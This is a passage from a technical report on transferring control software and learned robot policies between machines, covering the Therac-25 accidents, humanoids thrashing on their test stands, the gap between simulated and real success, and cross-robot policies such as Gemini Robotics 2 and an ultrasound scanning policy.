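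Nobody wrote down which hardware safeguards the software relied on, but its history suggests that some of it was written for a machine that had them. AECL started from the program for an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. Both machines had hardware that could work without a computer. The Therac-20 also had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, so its hardware would stop the beam if the software got the settings wrong.

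The Therac-25 lacked much of that hardware. AECL designed it for computer control from the outset, relied more on software for safety and decided not to carry over all the existing interlocks.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. One part of the program had already taken the beam settings from the first entry, while another part positioned the turntable in the beam's path according to the correction. The program apparently did not check that the two agreed. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose far below the one she had requested. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times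 as much. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another patient, who died on 1 May.

After hearing of the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the problem on his Therac-20. Its fuses had been blowing and its breakers tripping since the centre acquired it, up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it. Borger found that certain ways of editing the entries coincided with the blown fuses, and traced them to the same bug. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

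This comparison is the strongest evidence in these cases that hardware can determine whether a software error is dangerous, because the same error occurred on both machines. But it covers only the Tyler bug, and four of the six accidents happened elsewhere. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming all the accidents on a single cause, and point out that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe. They also reject the idea that software is safe to reuse because it has been heavily used, since safety depends on the system around the software and is "not a quality of the software itself".

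More of the usual testing would probably have missed the Tyler bug. The machine there had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and AECL's engineers then tried for a day to reproduce the malfunction and failed. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, reproduced it with the operator's help, but only after they realised that the edits had to be made quickly.

A useful check would have been to take each interlock that AECL left out, identify the software error it used to stop, and produce that error on purpose to see whether the beam came on. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure.

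Investigating the Therac-20's blown fuses could have revealed the bug before it hurt a patient, but there was little pressure to investigate while the machine kept shutting down safely. The buyer of a used autonomy module should therefore ask how often the old robot's protective systems activated, as well as how many accidents it had, because those systems may not come with the module. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If that software is in a removable module, the robot loses those backups when the module is removed.

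### Humanoids that thrashed on their stands

The closest examples to an accident with a learned controller are two 2025 videos of the Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid about 1.8 metres tall. The cause of neither incident is established well enough to group it with the three cases above.

Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, describes a July video from the robot-fighting company REK in which a robot hanging from a crane flails and brings the whole apparatus down, narrowly missing the technicians. Cix Liv of REK said that his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the policy assumed a floor that wasn't there. The explanation makes physical sense because a standing robot can correct a tilt by pushing against the floor, but a hanging one can't, so the sensors keep reporting an error and the policy keeps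 issuing corrections.

Liv was presumably in a position to know what happened, but nobody has independently verified the clip, some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, and he asked people to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs. His account is therefore only a plausible lead.

If this is true, the stand used to keep a robot from falling during a test created the mismatch. A simple check would block any walking or full-body policy until leg-joint readings show that the feet are carrying weight. The usual start-up advice might not have helped. The *H1 User Manual* from the reseller MYBOTSHOP describes starting the robot on a gantry and tells operators to confirm the control mode before starting their own software. Confirming the mode prevents two programs from sending conflicting commands, but it doesn't establish whether the robot is standing on anything.

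The earlier video, which spread in May 2025, is even weaker evidence. It shows an H1 tied to a stand by its head. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's theory that the tether made the robot's balance system react as if it were falling, but adds that the handlers might have run a program that misbehaved. Unitree hadn't confirmed either explanation. Knutsson, in *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, presents the tether theory as the root cause, citing unnamed engineers and experts. The accounts also disagree on the setting. Ngo says it was a factory, while the YouTube channel says it was a public event.

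### Why there is no accident rate

These cases prove that mismatches can cause serious accidents, but they don't show how often they do. Estimating that rate would require a count of how many times people moved control software to a different machine, including the times when nothing went wrong, and nobody keeps one. The YFQ-42A comes closest to having such a count, but one crash in about 43 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 12% per flight, and General Atomics has since changed the software.

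The sample is also badly skewed toward dramatic failures. A rocket explosion leads to a public inquiry, and a flailing humanoid robot attracts a large audience. If a floor scrubber clips a shelf because its new computer is slow to brake, the only result is probably a repair bill. Minor accidents of that kind could be common without leaving any public record.

The missing checks were less obvious at the time than they look in hindsight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviewers in a programme of that size catch thousands of potential failures, and that errors like the fatal one aren't easy to spot. Engineers had listed horizontal bias among the variables at risk, but an outside reviewer was unlikely to find the reasoning for clearing it in the project's documents.

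None of these documented accidents involved a removable learned module, but that is only weak reassurance, since such modules are new and few people have moved them between robots. Mismatches may also be harder to find in learned modules than in the older software. Ariane's investigators could identify the conversion that failed, and a careful reader of the code could have found it before the launch. A neural network trained for a 15-kilogram robot has no line of code that gives the robot's weight, so an inspector would have to find that assumption by testing.

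## How well does behaviour trained in simulation work on the real robot?

Policies trained entirely in simulation now run on real robots and occasionally do better than the simulator predicted, but they also fail at tasks that looked easy in simulation. The research institute Ai2 trained its MolmoBot policies without real-robot data, and *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that one of them opened 78% of simulated doors but succeeded in only two of nine attempts on real doors. A good simulated score justifies trying a policy on a robot, but it is weak evidence that the robot will be safe.

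Engineers narrow the gap between simulation and the real robot in four ways. They measure the robot and correct the simulator, learn a model of its motors, train the policy on many varied robots, or let the policy adapt as it runs. Most projects combine several of these methods. An operator who moves a module to a new body needs to know which methods the module's developers used, because measurements of the old robot's motors don't describe the new one's.

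### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

System identification means choosing the simulator's physical properties, θ, so that it reproduces motion recorded on the real robot. An engineer sends the robot a series of commands, records how it moves, and then sends the simulated robot the same commands. A search looks for the values that bring the two motions closest together:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ ‖ x_t(real) − x_t(simulated, θ) ‖²

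Suppose a torque of 4 newton-metres accelerates a real joint at 20 rad/s² but the simulated joint at 25 rad/s². Ignoring friction, inertia is torque divided by acceleration, so the engineer should raise the simulated joint's inertia from 0.16 to 0.20 kg·m².

A search over simulator settings can adjust only the quantities it includes. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested such a search on a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid, using a second simulator in place of the real world. They varied the position of the centre of mass, the mass of the robot's base and the controller gains. When they replayed one second of motion, the average position error fell only from 80.8 to 77.6 millimetres. Most of the difference between the two simulators evidently came from something else, or the right settings lay between the coarse values that the search tried.

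Their own method leaves the simulator's settings alone and learns a correction to the commands:

s_{t+1} = f_sim( s_t, a_t + π^Δ(s_t, a_t) )

Here s is the robot's state, a is the command and π^Δ is a small policy trained only to make the simulated robot move as the real one did. If the real motors are too weak for a jump that works in simulation, π^Δ learns to shrink the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The engineers then hold π^Δ fixed, retrain the main policy in the corrected simulator, and install it on the robot without π^Δ. In the same one-second replay, this cut the error to 37.9 millimetres.

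Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings of the real robot, but the jumps and kicks overheated the motors and two G1 robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore made only 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints. On the real robot, the average position error during a kick dropped from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. In a basketball celebration that was not in the correction's training data, it dropped from 159 to 112 millimetres. These errors measure how closely the robot followed the intended motion, not how often it fell.

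### Learning how the motors behave

Motors are often the hardest part of a robot to simulate. Those of the four-legged robot ANYmal are difficult because each drives its joint through a spring, and the electronics and software add delays. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) modelled the motors with a small neural network instead of equations. They moved the robot's feet along wave-shaped paths at 1 to 25 cycles per second, pushed the robot by hand, and recorded its twelve joints 400 times a second. Less than four minutes of recording produced more than a million examples. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from the joint's current position error and speed and their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

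On recordings held back for testing, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect, instant motors. The network's error rose to 0.97 on motion produced by the finished walking policies. That is still good, but it shows that a learned motor model is most accurate on the kind of motion it was trained on.

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies by the same procedure with two other motor models, one that assumed ideal motors and one that used detailed equations they had tuned for more than a week. With either policy, the real robot fell before completing a step. With the policy trained using the network, it walked for five minutes without a failure. A poor motor model alone can therefore be enough to make a transfer fail.

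A new body with different motors would need its own recordings, including torque measurements that many common robots can't supply. But small changes may not matter. Over more than three months, people added about 2 kg of equipment to ANYmal and fitted one drive with a spring three times stiffer, and the old policies still worked. The paper gives no success rates for the altered robot.

### Training on many robots at once

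In domain randomisation, the simulator draws the robot's properties θ before each run from a distribution p(θ) that the developer has chosen. Training looks for

max over π of E[ J(π, θ) ], with θ drawn from p(θ)

where J(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π earns on a robot with properties θ. Hwangbo's group used 30 versions of ANYmal, with link masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres.

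The E in the formula is an average, so training can select a policy that fails on some robots. Suppose 90% of the simulated robots are light and 10% are heavy. A policy that scores 100 on light robots and 0 on heavy ones averages 90, while a policy that scores 85 on both averages 85. Training would select the first policy, even though it's useless on heavy robots.

The same arithmetic explains why a new body can lie inside every range and still be unfamiliar to the policy. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped, with these ranges among others:

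| Property | Training range | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | Above 5.4 kg |
| Motor strength | 90% to 110% | Below 92% |
| Friction with the ground | 0.05 to 4.5 | Below about 0.5 |
| Joint stiffness, K_p | 50 to 60 | Below 51 |
| Joint damping, K_d | 0.4 to 0.8 | Below 0.44 |

The last column is an illustration, and it assumes that the hard end of each range is the heavy, weak, slippery or loosely controlled one. If a new body fell in the hardest tenth of all five ranges, an installer who checked each property against its range would approve it. But if the simulator draws each property evenly and independently, the chance of drawing such a body is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Training lasted 1.2 billion steps at 100 steps per simulated second, which is about 139 days of walking. Only about two minutes of that would have been on a robot like the new one. Even if the policy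 scored nothing in those two minutes, its average score would drop by only about 0.001%, so training would do little to correct the failure.

Training in simulation can miss conditions in which several of a robot's properties change together. Kumar's group described motor strength with twelve numbers, one for each motor. If the simulator drew each number independently, all twelve would fall in the weaker half of the range only once in 4,096 draws on average. On a real robot, a weak battery weakens all twelve motors at once.

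A policy can work despite thin coverage in training, because neural networks often cope with cases somewhat beyond their training. With its adaptation method switched on, the A1 carried 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. But the Lite3 described earlier veered off course under a side load that was just within its training ranges. An installer can't tell whether a policy will work on a new body without testing the two together.

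Developers could widen the ranges of simulated conditions, but a policy that has to work on everything tends to become cautious and slow. MolmoBot relies on variety more heavily than the earlier projects. Ai2 generated 1.7 million demonstrations in about 94,000 simulated scenes, varying lighting, textures, friction, inertia and joint damping. It also tilted the simulated wrist camera by up to 4 degrees and rolled it by up to 8, so the training would cover a bracket mounted 2 degrees off. Adding more classes of object kept improving results in simulation, but results on the real robot soon levelled off. Each real-robot figure came from only 30 trials, which might have been too few to show a small gain.

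### Adapting while the robot runs

Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method of Kumar and colleagues, tries to work out what body and ground the policy is dealing with. In simulation, the policy first learns to walk with inside information. A network condenses 17 facts about the robot and terrain, such as payload and friction, into a summary z of eight numbers, and the policy uses z when it chooses a command:

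a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

A real robot has no access to those 17 facts, so a second network learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. For example, if a leg keeps moving less than the policy commanded, the robot may be carrying a load. On the A1, this network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy sets joint targets a hundred times a second.

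In simulation, the adapting policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with randomisation alone. A policy given the true value of z succeeded in 76.2%, so estimating z gave most of the benefit of knowing it. The tests were harsh because they redrew the robot's properties about once a second on average, and some values lay outside the training ranges.

The tests on the real robot were smaller, with five trials for each indoor task. The A1 stepped down 15 centimetres in 80% of trials and crossed a foam mattress in every trial. Outdoors, it walked on sand and mud without failing and descended the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had never trained on stairs. None of these tasks has a matching simulated success rate, so the results show that the robot could adapt but not how well the simulator had predicted its performance.

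### Simulated and real success side by side

When commanded to run at 1.6 m/s, Hwangbo's ANYmal robot reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s in reality. This close agreement on one well-measured robot was an achievement in 2019, but later results vary much more.

*From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCoach, a language-model agent that writes training code for a robot policy, studies the results, including videos, and revises the code. Across four tasks, its policies had an average success rate of 0.64 in simulation and 0.68 on the real robot, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for setups prepared by people. The table shows its results for each task alongside those for MolmoBot and *robo-gym* (2020), an older training toolkit.

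| Source | Task | Real trials | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *robo-gym* | Reach a goal without hitting an obstacle | 100 | 93% | 95% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Pick up an object and place it | 120 | 64% | 79% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Open a door | 9 | 78% | 22% |
| Lei and colleagues | Put a banana on a plate | 10 | 77% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues | Stack cubes | 10 | 51% | 50% |
| Lei and colleagues | Place a container on a plate | 18 | 77% | 83% |
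| Lei and colleagues | Hit a block with a hammer | 18 | 49% | 100% |

RoboCoach's average success rates of 0.64 and 0.68 are close largely because the differences between simulated and real results on the banana and hammer tasks were in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. On a typical task, the simulated and real rates differed by about 24 percentage points. Some of that difference is due to chance, because there were so few trials. On the banana task, the improvement over the human setup was one more success in ten attempts.

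RoboCoach only partly tests transfer from simulation. Lei's group fine-tuned the container and hammer policies only on demonstrations from a real Franka arm, and the other two policies on a mixture that was mostly simulated. The simulated robot in that benchmark normally has two arms, so some of the simulated scores may describe different hardware. The results suggest that improvements in simulation can accompany improvements on a real robot, but they don't show that the success rate in one predicts the success rate in the other.

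MolmoBot's two results need similar care. The 64% is an average over seven simulated benchmarks, some of which tested only picking, and the real pick-and-place trials used different objects and rooms. The real robot also had 60 seconds per attempt, compared with 40 in simulation. For doors, hardware faults interfered with the real trials, which used a two-armed wheeled robot called the RB-Y1. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the poor result, because a robot with a true success rate of 78% would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand sets of nine trials. The faults, the particular doors or the simulator must account for most of the gap. Whatever the main cause, the faults matter to users because a module has to work on hardware that sometimes goes wrong.

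In *RoboBuilder* (2026), language models designed robots to cross obstacles. At the two easier levels, about two in three simulated successes carried over to the real robots (127 of 188 tries), and the share was lower for harder obstacles. In another test, four robots each attempted ten obstacles. They passed 19 of the 40 attempts in simulation and 19 in reality, but each robot's own count differed by one between the two. One design crossed a gap in simulation but failed when it started 50 milliseconds late, a delay too short for anyone to notice when switching on a robot.

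A simulator can still be useful for choosing between policies when the success rates it predicts are wrong. *RoboCoach* (2026), a separate system with the same name, predicts outcomes with a learned model of the world instead of a physics simulator. Across 22 pairs of tasks and policies, its predictions correlated at 0.82 with real success. That would help a developer decide which policy to try first. But the correlation would be the same if every predicted success rate were 20 percentage points higher, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the chosen policy is good enough.

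Adjusting a controller after trials on the real robot can greatly improve its performance. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) describes a soccer robot whose developers adjusted its hand-written controller until it did well in simulation. It then succeeded in only about a quarter of 90 real trials. Three corrections based on logs from those trials raised success to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%. The controller wasn't a learned policy, but the case suggests that a module's score in simulation and its first trials on a new robot can both be poor guides to how well it will work there after adjustment.

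### How often a robot fails, and how badly

A success rate doesn't distinguish between types of failure. In *robo-gym*'s simulated trials, the robot hit an obstacle three times and ran out of time four times. In the real trials, it hit an obstacle five times and never ran out of time. The success rate rose from 93% to 95% even though there were more collisions. The increase in collisions could easily be chance, but a reader who saw only the success rates wouldn't know to check.

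For safety, the expected harm per run is a better measure:

H = Σ p_k c_k

where p_k is the probability of a type of failure and c_k is the harm it causes. If running out of time costs 1 unit and a collision costs 100, the simulated trials give 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.04. The real trials give 0.05 × 100 = 5. On those invented costs, the real robot did about 64% more harm per run with a better success rate.

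Most robot papers report only the success rate. Ai2 reasonably counted a high-speed collision as a failed trial, but it counted running out of time the same way. MolmoBot's 79% success rate therefore leaves 25 failures that could range from a dropped apple to an arm striking the table. Lei's group acknowledges that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't fully measure near misses or safety-critical failures.

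Tests can also produce the least data about the worst failures. When a method failed drastically on the A1, Kumar's group stopped after two trials to protect the robot. That was reasonable, but a buyer shouldn't take the small number of trials as evidence that such failures are rare.

In tests of getting up after a fall, ANYmal succeeded from all nine starting positions, including one almost upside down. A robot that failed 28% of the time would still succeed nine times in a row in about one in twenty such tests. The count also doesn't record how hard the legs swung, so a robot can pass the test and still injure someone beside it. Hwangbo's group had to adjust the training reward several times because dangers such as violent impacts and fast-moving legs were hard to express in it.

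### Testing a module that adjusts itself

Adaptation is useful for a removable module because the new body will never match the old one exactly, but it also makes it harder to claim that the module has been tested. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, both networks stay fixed after installation, so a check of the software files would find no changes. But the policy's commands depend on z, which may take values on a new body that it never took in the tests, so the same software may behave differently from how it did in testing.

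This is manageable if testers treat the two networks as a single policy with half a second of memory. They then have to test it across a range of bodies and situations, including sudden changes, and should also test what happens when the estimate of z stops updating. Without its adaptation network, Kumar's policy succeeded in only 52.1% of simulated runs, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained without one. On the real A1, the unadapted policy mostly stood still under heavy loads and seldom fell, but a faster or taller robot might fail less safely.

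Adaptation takes time as well. The estimate can begin to change within a tenth of a second, but it takes half a second for the history to contain only data from the new conditions. In that time, the A1 covers about 17 centimetres at its top training speed of 0.35 m/s. The wheeled robot in the earlier example would cover 75 centimetres, more than the 70 centimetres it had for stopping.

Retraining after installation is a bigger change, because it alters the policy's weights. During its real-robot trials, Lei's RoboCoach proposed new settings, trained again and kept the best version. Each round produced a new policy, and test results for the previous one don't automatically apply to it. The ASAP approach is easier to assure because its engineers adjust the policy to the robot before the final installation, so they can freeze the result and test that exact policy on that robot. However, they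 have to take new measurements, and may break more robots, each time the module moves to a sufficiently different body.

A self-adjusting module can also hide a problem, as feedback did for the box-carrying robot described earlier. Kumar's group wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oily sheet, which it managed in 90% of runs. In one run they examined closely, the robot slipped, adapted and recovered roughly its normal stepping rhythm, but its knee torque settled slightly higher than before and its estimate of z did not return to its earlier value. Someone watching would have seen the robot walk almost normally. An operator should therefore have the module record its estimate of z and its torques, and compare both with the values from the tests.

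## How well does one trained policy work on a different robot?

The adaptive policies described so far coped with new loads and slippery floors, but only on the type of robot they were trained for. A removable module may have to run a robot of another make, with different joints, gripper and low-level controller. Several groups have transferred policies between different real robots, with success ranging from "not high" to 100%. Success seems to depend most on whether the developers had data from the new robot and how much of the old sensing equipment moved across with the policy. Nearly all the results come from robot arms, which can usually stop when something goes wrong, so the results are a poor guide to machines that have to keep their balance.

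### How one policy can drive several bodies

A common way to use one policy on different robots is a shared action format. Arms differ in their joints, but nearly all end in a hand or gripper, so a policy can command the hand and leave the joints to each robot's own software. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) described each action with seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper opens.

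Those seven numbers don't mean the same thing on every robot. O'Neill's group scaled the actions in each dataset separately and did not align the directions in which different robots measured them. A number could also stand for a position on one robot and a speed on another. Suppose a policy outputs 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hand moves 1 centimetre on a robot whose recorded steps went up to 2 centimetres, but 5 centimetres on a robot whose steps went up to 10. A model may learn to recognise a robot from its camera pictures if that robot was in the training data, but somebody has to supply the scale for a new robot. Using the second robot's scale on the first would make the hand move five times too far.

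Even a correctly scaled command can be much harder for one arm than for another. Take an arm with two links of lengths a and b, and let φ be the bend at the elbow, which is zero when the arm is straight. The distance r from shoulder to hand follows from

r² = a² + b² + 2ab cos φ

and to move the hand outwards at speed v, the elbow has to turn at

v·r / (ab sin φ)

A policy might send two different arms the same command to move the hand outwards at 10 centimetres per second. When the hand is 79 centimetres from the shoulder, an arm with two 50-centimetre links turns its elbow at about 0.33 radians per second. An arm with two 40-centimetre links is almost straight at that distance, so it has to turn its elbow at 1.6 radians per second, nearly five times as fast. The shorter arm can't reach 81 centimetres at all.

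Another method gives the policy a description of the body as an extra input, so that u = π(o, e), where e might list link lengths, joint limits and strength. Some models learn e as a short string of numbers for each robot in the training data, so a new robot has no e until someone trains one. A policy can also estimate e from how the body responds, much as the A1's adaptation network did, but the robot then has to start moving before the policy has that estimate.

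Developers can also give each type of robot its own output layer. A shared network turns the sensor readings into features h, and robot i then gets its command from

u_i = W_i h + b_i

where W_i and b_i are weights that belong to that robot alone. A quadruped's layer would have twelve outputs, one for each joint, and a humanoid's would have more. The shared part moves to a new robot for free, but the output layer has to learn from that robot's data.

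Finally, developers can fine-tune a policy by continuing its training on demonstrations from the new robot. Like any retraining, this produces a new policy that needs its own tests. Projects often combine these methods.

### Borrowing data from other robots

*Open X-Embodiment* established that pooling data from different robots can work, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot, with more than a million recorded runs. In four of five settings where data were scarce, RT-1-X, a network trained on data from nine kinds of robot arm, beat the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where data were plentiful, it didn't beat a model trained only on data from the robot being tested. These tests used robots that RT-1-X had already trained on, so although they show that data from other robots can help, they don't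 show that the policy can run an unfamiliar robot.

The newer *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested a model on new tasks, using a robot it had already trained on, a two-armed AgiBot. "Zero-shot" means without any training examples of the thing being tested, which in this comparison was the tasks. When the developers added 10 to 20 minutes of video of another two-armed robot, with no record of the commands it had received, average progress on the new tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. Progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the rate of complete success was probably lower. The developers suggest that robot video helped more than video of people because both robots have two arms with simple grippers.

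### Robots the policy has never seen

Vision-language-action models start from a network trained on pictures and text and learn to output robot movements. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) report in *LAP* that existing models of this kind rarely work on a new robot without fine-tuning, even if the only difference is a changed gripper or a moved wrist camera. They say a shared format for hand movements doesn't solve the problem.

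The method from Zha's group describes each movement in plain words during training, such as "move left 5 cm". The starting network can already interpret those words, so training overwrites less of what it has learned than if it had to predict arbitrary codes. Half of the descriptions use the robot's base as the reference and half use the hand, and the instruction to the model specifies which. A smaller network, trained at the same time, learns the precise movements and controls the robot 25 times a second. Zha's group kept the design of π0.5, the model that lost accuracy when the robot's base moved, and changed only how the main network learned about actions, so the comparison is good evidence that describing movements in plain words helps.

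*RDT2* (2026) uses no robot data. Its developers trained it on recordings of people using a handheld gripper, then ran it on robots that were new to it. Zha and colleagues point out that this assumes the new robot has the same gripper design and wrist camera as the handheld device, which rules out many real swaps between robots.

*SkelWAM* (2026) tested one policy on ten unseen robots, probably in simulation. *LM-X* (2026) used four real robots but fine-tuned its model on demonstrations of every task it tested.

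| Source | Data from the target robot in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | No | Over 50% average success, about twice the best earlier model |
| *RDT2* | No | Basic tasks possible, but success "not high" |
| *SkelWAM* | No | 43.3% success in 1,000 attempts |
| *LM-X* | Yes, for every task | 73.5% average success on seven tasks |

The gap between 50% and 73.5% does not measure the value of the extra data, because the tasks and robots differ too much. *LM-X* also shows that data from the target robot does not guarantee good performance. Two other models given the same number of demonstrations averaged only 50.7% and 36.4%. *LM-X*'s original training did not include one of the four robots, the Loong S1, but the model received demonstrations from it before the tests.

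An average over several robots is also of little use to someone who owns one of them. *SkelWAM* succeeded in only 13% of attempts on the UR5e, a common industrial arm. Success on seven-joint arms ranged from 19% to 62%, so the number of joints was a poor guide to performance. The task mattered at least as much, with success at about 61% on two groups of tasks and 15% and 18% on the other two. Even so, the field is improving quickly from a low base, since the best competing method succeeded in 7.1% of attempts overall.

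### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a shared policy for different robots, on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model controls both full humanoids and two-armed robots. The same fixed weights ran three setups: an Apollo 2 humanoid with SharpaWave hands, the same humanoid with Inspire hands, and a pair of Franka arms with a gripper. Together, these setups cover two bodies and three kinds of hand. DeepMind presents them as robots the model was built to control and treats adaptation to new robots separately, so the model had almost certainly trained on data from all three.

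According to DeepMind's own charts, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the humanoid with Inspire hands scored 68.4% on picking things up from a table, 76.3% from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor. With SharpaWave hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The Franka arms scored 74.2% on general picking and placing and 89.6% on precise insertion.

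Each setup did different tasks, so the results don't show that the model is better at driving the Franka arms than the humanoid. To separate the effect of the body, DeepMind would have to run the same tasks on each one and compare the shared model with a model trained for that body alone. Nobody independent has published tests either. For safety, the floor figure needs the most explanation. A humanoid that misses an object while standing at a table has only failed at its task, but one that loses its balance while crouching may fall on somebody. The percentages don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

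A smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is closer to a removable module because it runs on the robot's own computer. Parada says it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), charts success against hours of data per task on two robots that were not in the model's training data before fine-tuning. With more data, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101. The previous version reached only 33.3% and 6.7%, respectively.

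A robot "adapted in a few hours" may still fail one attempt in four, or nearly half of them. The Dexmate percentages are all consistent with 45 trials per data point. If that is the number, the 75.6% success rate could reflect a true rate from about 61% to 86%.

The small model has trouble with robots that have many joints, according to its model card, although Parada's announcement offers it for "any robot". The card also reports that testers evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and it does not cover the risks of mobile machines. It recommends separate controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. An operator who moved the model to a new robot would therefore need to find or build those parts again.

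### An ultrasound policy on two different arms

The most informative test of moving a policy between two real robot arms comes from medicine. In *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound*, Bi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained policies to slide an ultrasound probe over a person's body to find the kidney, gallbladder or liver, or to follow the radial artery along the forearm. They trained the policies on 294 demonstrations with a handheld probe and used no robot data. They ran the policies first on a Franka Panda and then, without retraining, on a KUKA LBR iiwa, which also has seven joints.

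The policies transferred partly because they measured the probe's position from the place where it first touched the skin. If T_start is the probe's position and orientation at first contact and T_now is the current one, the policy uses

T_rel = (T_start)⁻¹ T_now

Suppose somebody moves or turns the robot's base. Both measurements then change by the same transformation B, and

(B T_start)⁻¹ (B T_now) = (T_start)⁻¹ B⁻¹ B T_now = T_rel

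so the change cancels out. The group tested this on the Franka by turning the setup through 90 degrees. The policy followed the artery in 94% of 50 trials, while a version that measured from the robot's base failed in all ten.

The hardware also made the transfer easier, because the group moved the probe, force sensor and wrist camera from one arm to the other as a single unit. Only the arm and its controller changed, so the camera view and force sensing were the same on both. Transfer would be harder for a module that relied on the new robot's own cameras.

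The p-value is the probability of getting a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if the two arms were equally good. It comes from Fisher's exact test on the published counts.

| Task | Franka success (50 trials) | KUKA success (30 trials) | p-value | Mean time, Franka and KUKA | Mean peak force, Franka and KUKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 96.0% | 100.0% | 0.53 | 5.7 s and 12.7 s | 4.3 N and 5.7 N |
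| Gallbladder | 94.0% | 86.7% | 0.42 | 9.7 s and 18.2 s | 3.3 N and 4.4 N |
| Liver | 88.0% | 93.3% | 0.70 | 9.5 s and 10.5 s | 3.8 N and 4.6 N |
| Radial artery | 94.0% | 83.3% | 0.14 | 11.7 s and 24.6 s | 4.4 N and 6.3 N |

Chance could easily explain each difference in success, but this doesn't show that the arms perform equally well. The artery results are consistent with the KUKA being anywhere from slightly better than the Franka to about 25 percentage points worse. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 94% to 84% would have required at least 150 trials on each arm. The KUKA trials also involved only five people, compared with 16 for the Franka, and repeated scans of one person provide less information than scans of different people.

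However, the KUKA took about twice as long on three of the four tasks, and chance is not a plausible explanation even with so few participants. Bi and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the arms' low-level controllers and dynamics. This makes sense because the policy sends target positions 30 times a second, and each arm's own controller determines how quickly the arm follows them. After every eight targets, the policy plans again from the probe's actual position, so an arm that lags makes less progress with each plan. The group could have tested this explanation by retuning the KUKA's controller and repeating the scans.

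They give the same explanation for the lower success rate on the artery, arguing that the controller differences have more time to add up over a long sweep. That may be right, but the p-value is 0.14, so the lower rate could be due to chance.

Peak force matters more than either for the person under the probe. Bi and colleagues describe the forces on the two arms as similar, but the KUKA pressed harder on all four tasks, by 21% to 43%. The forces were still far below the 17.4 newtons they cite as the average maximum in manual abdominal scans of people of normal weight, so nobody was in obvious danger. However, the averages exclude failed scans, including any that pressed too hard. The group also doesn't report how often the KUKA stopped by itself at the right moment, which the Franka did in at least 93% of its successful scans. A buyer who looked only at the overall success rates of 93.0%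 and 90.8% would not see the difference in force or the missing data on stopping.

### Transferring a movement without a learned policy

In 2026, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, took a different approach that doesn't rely on AI. Their method, which they call "kinematic intelligence", transfers a demonstrated movement to another robot by analysing the joint limits, so it needs an accurate description of the new robot but no training data from it.

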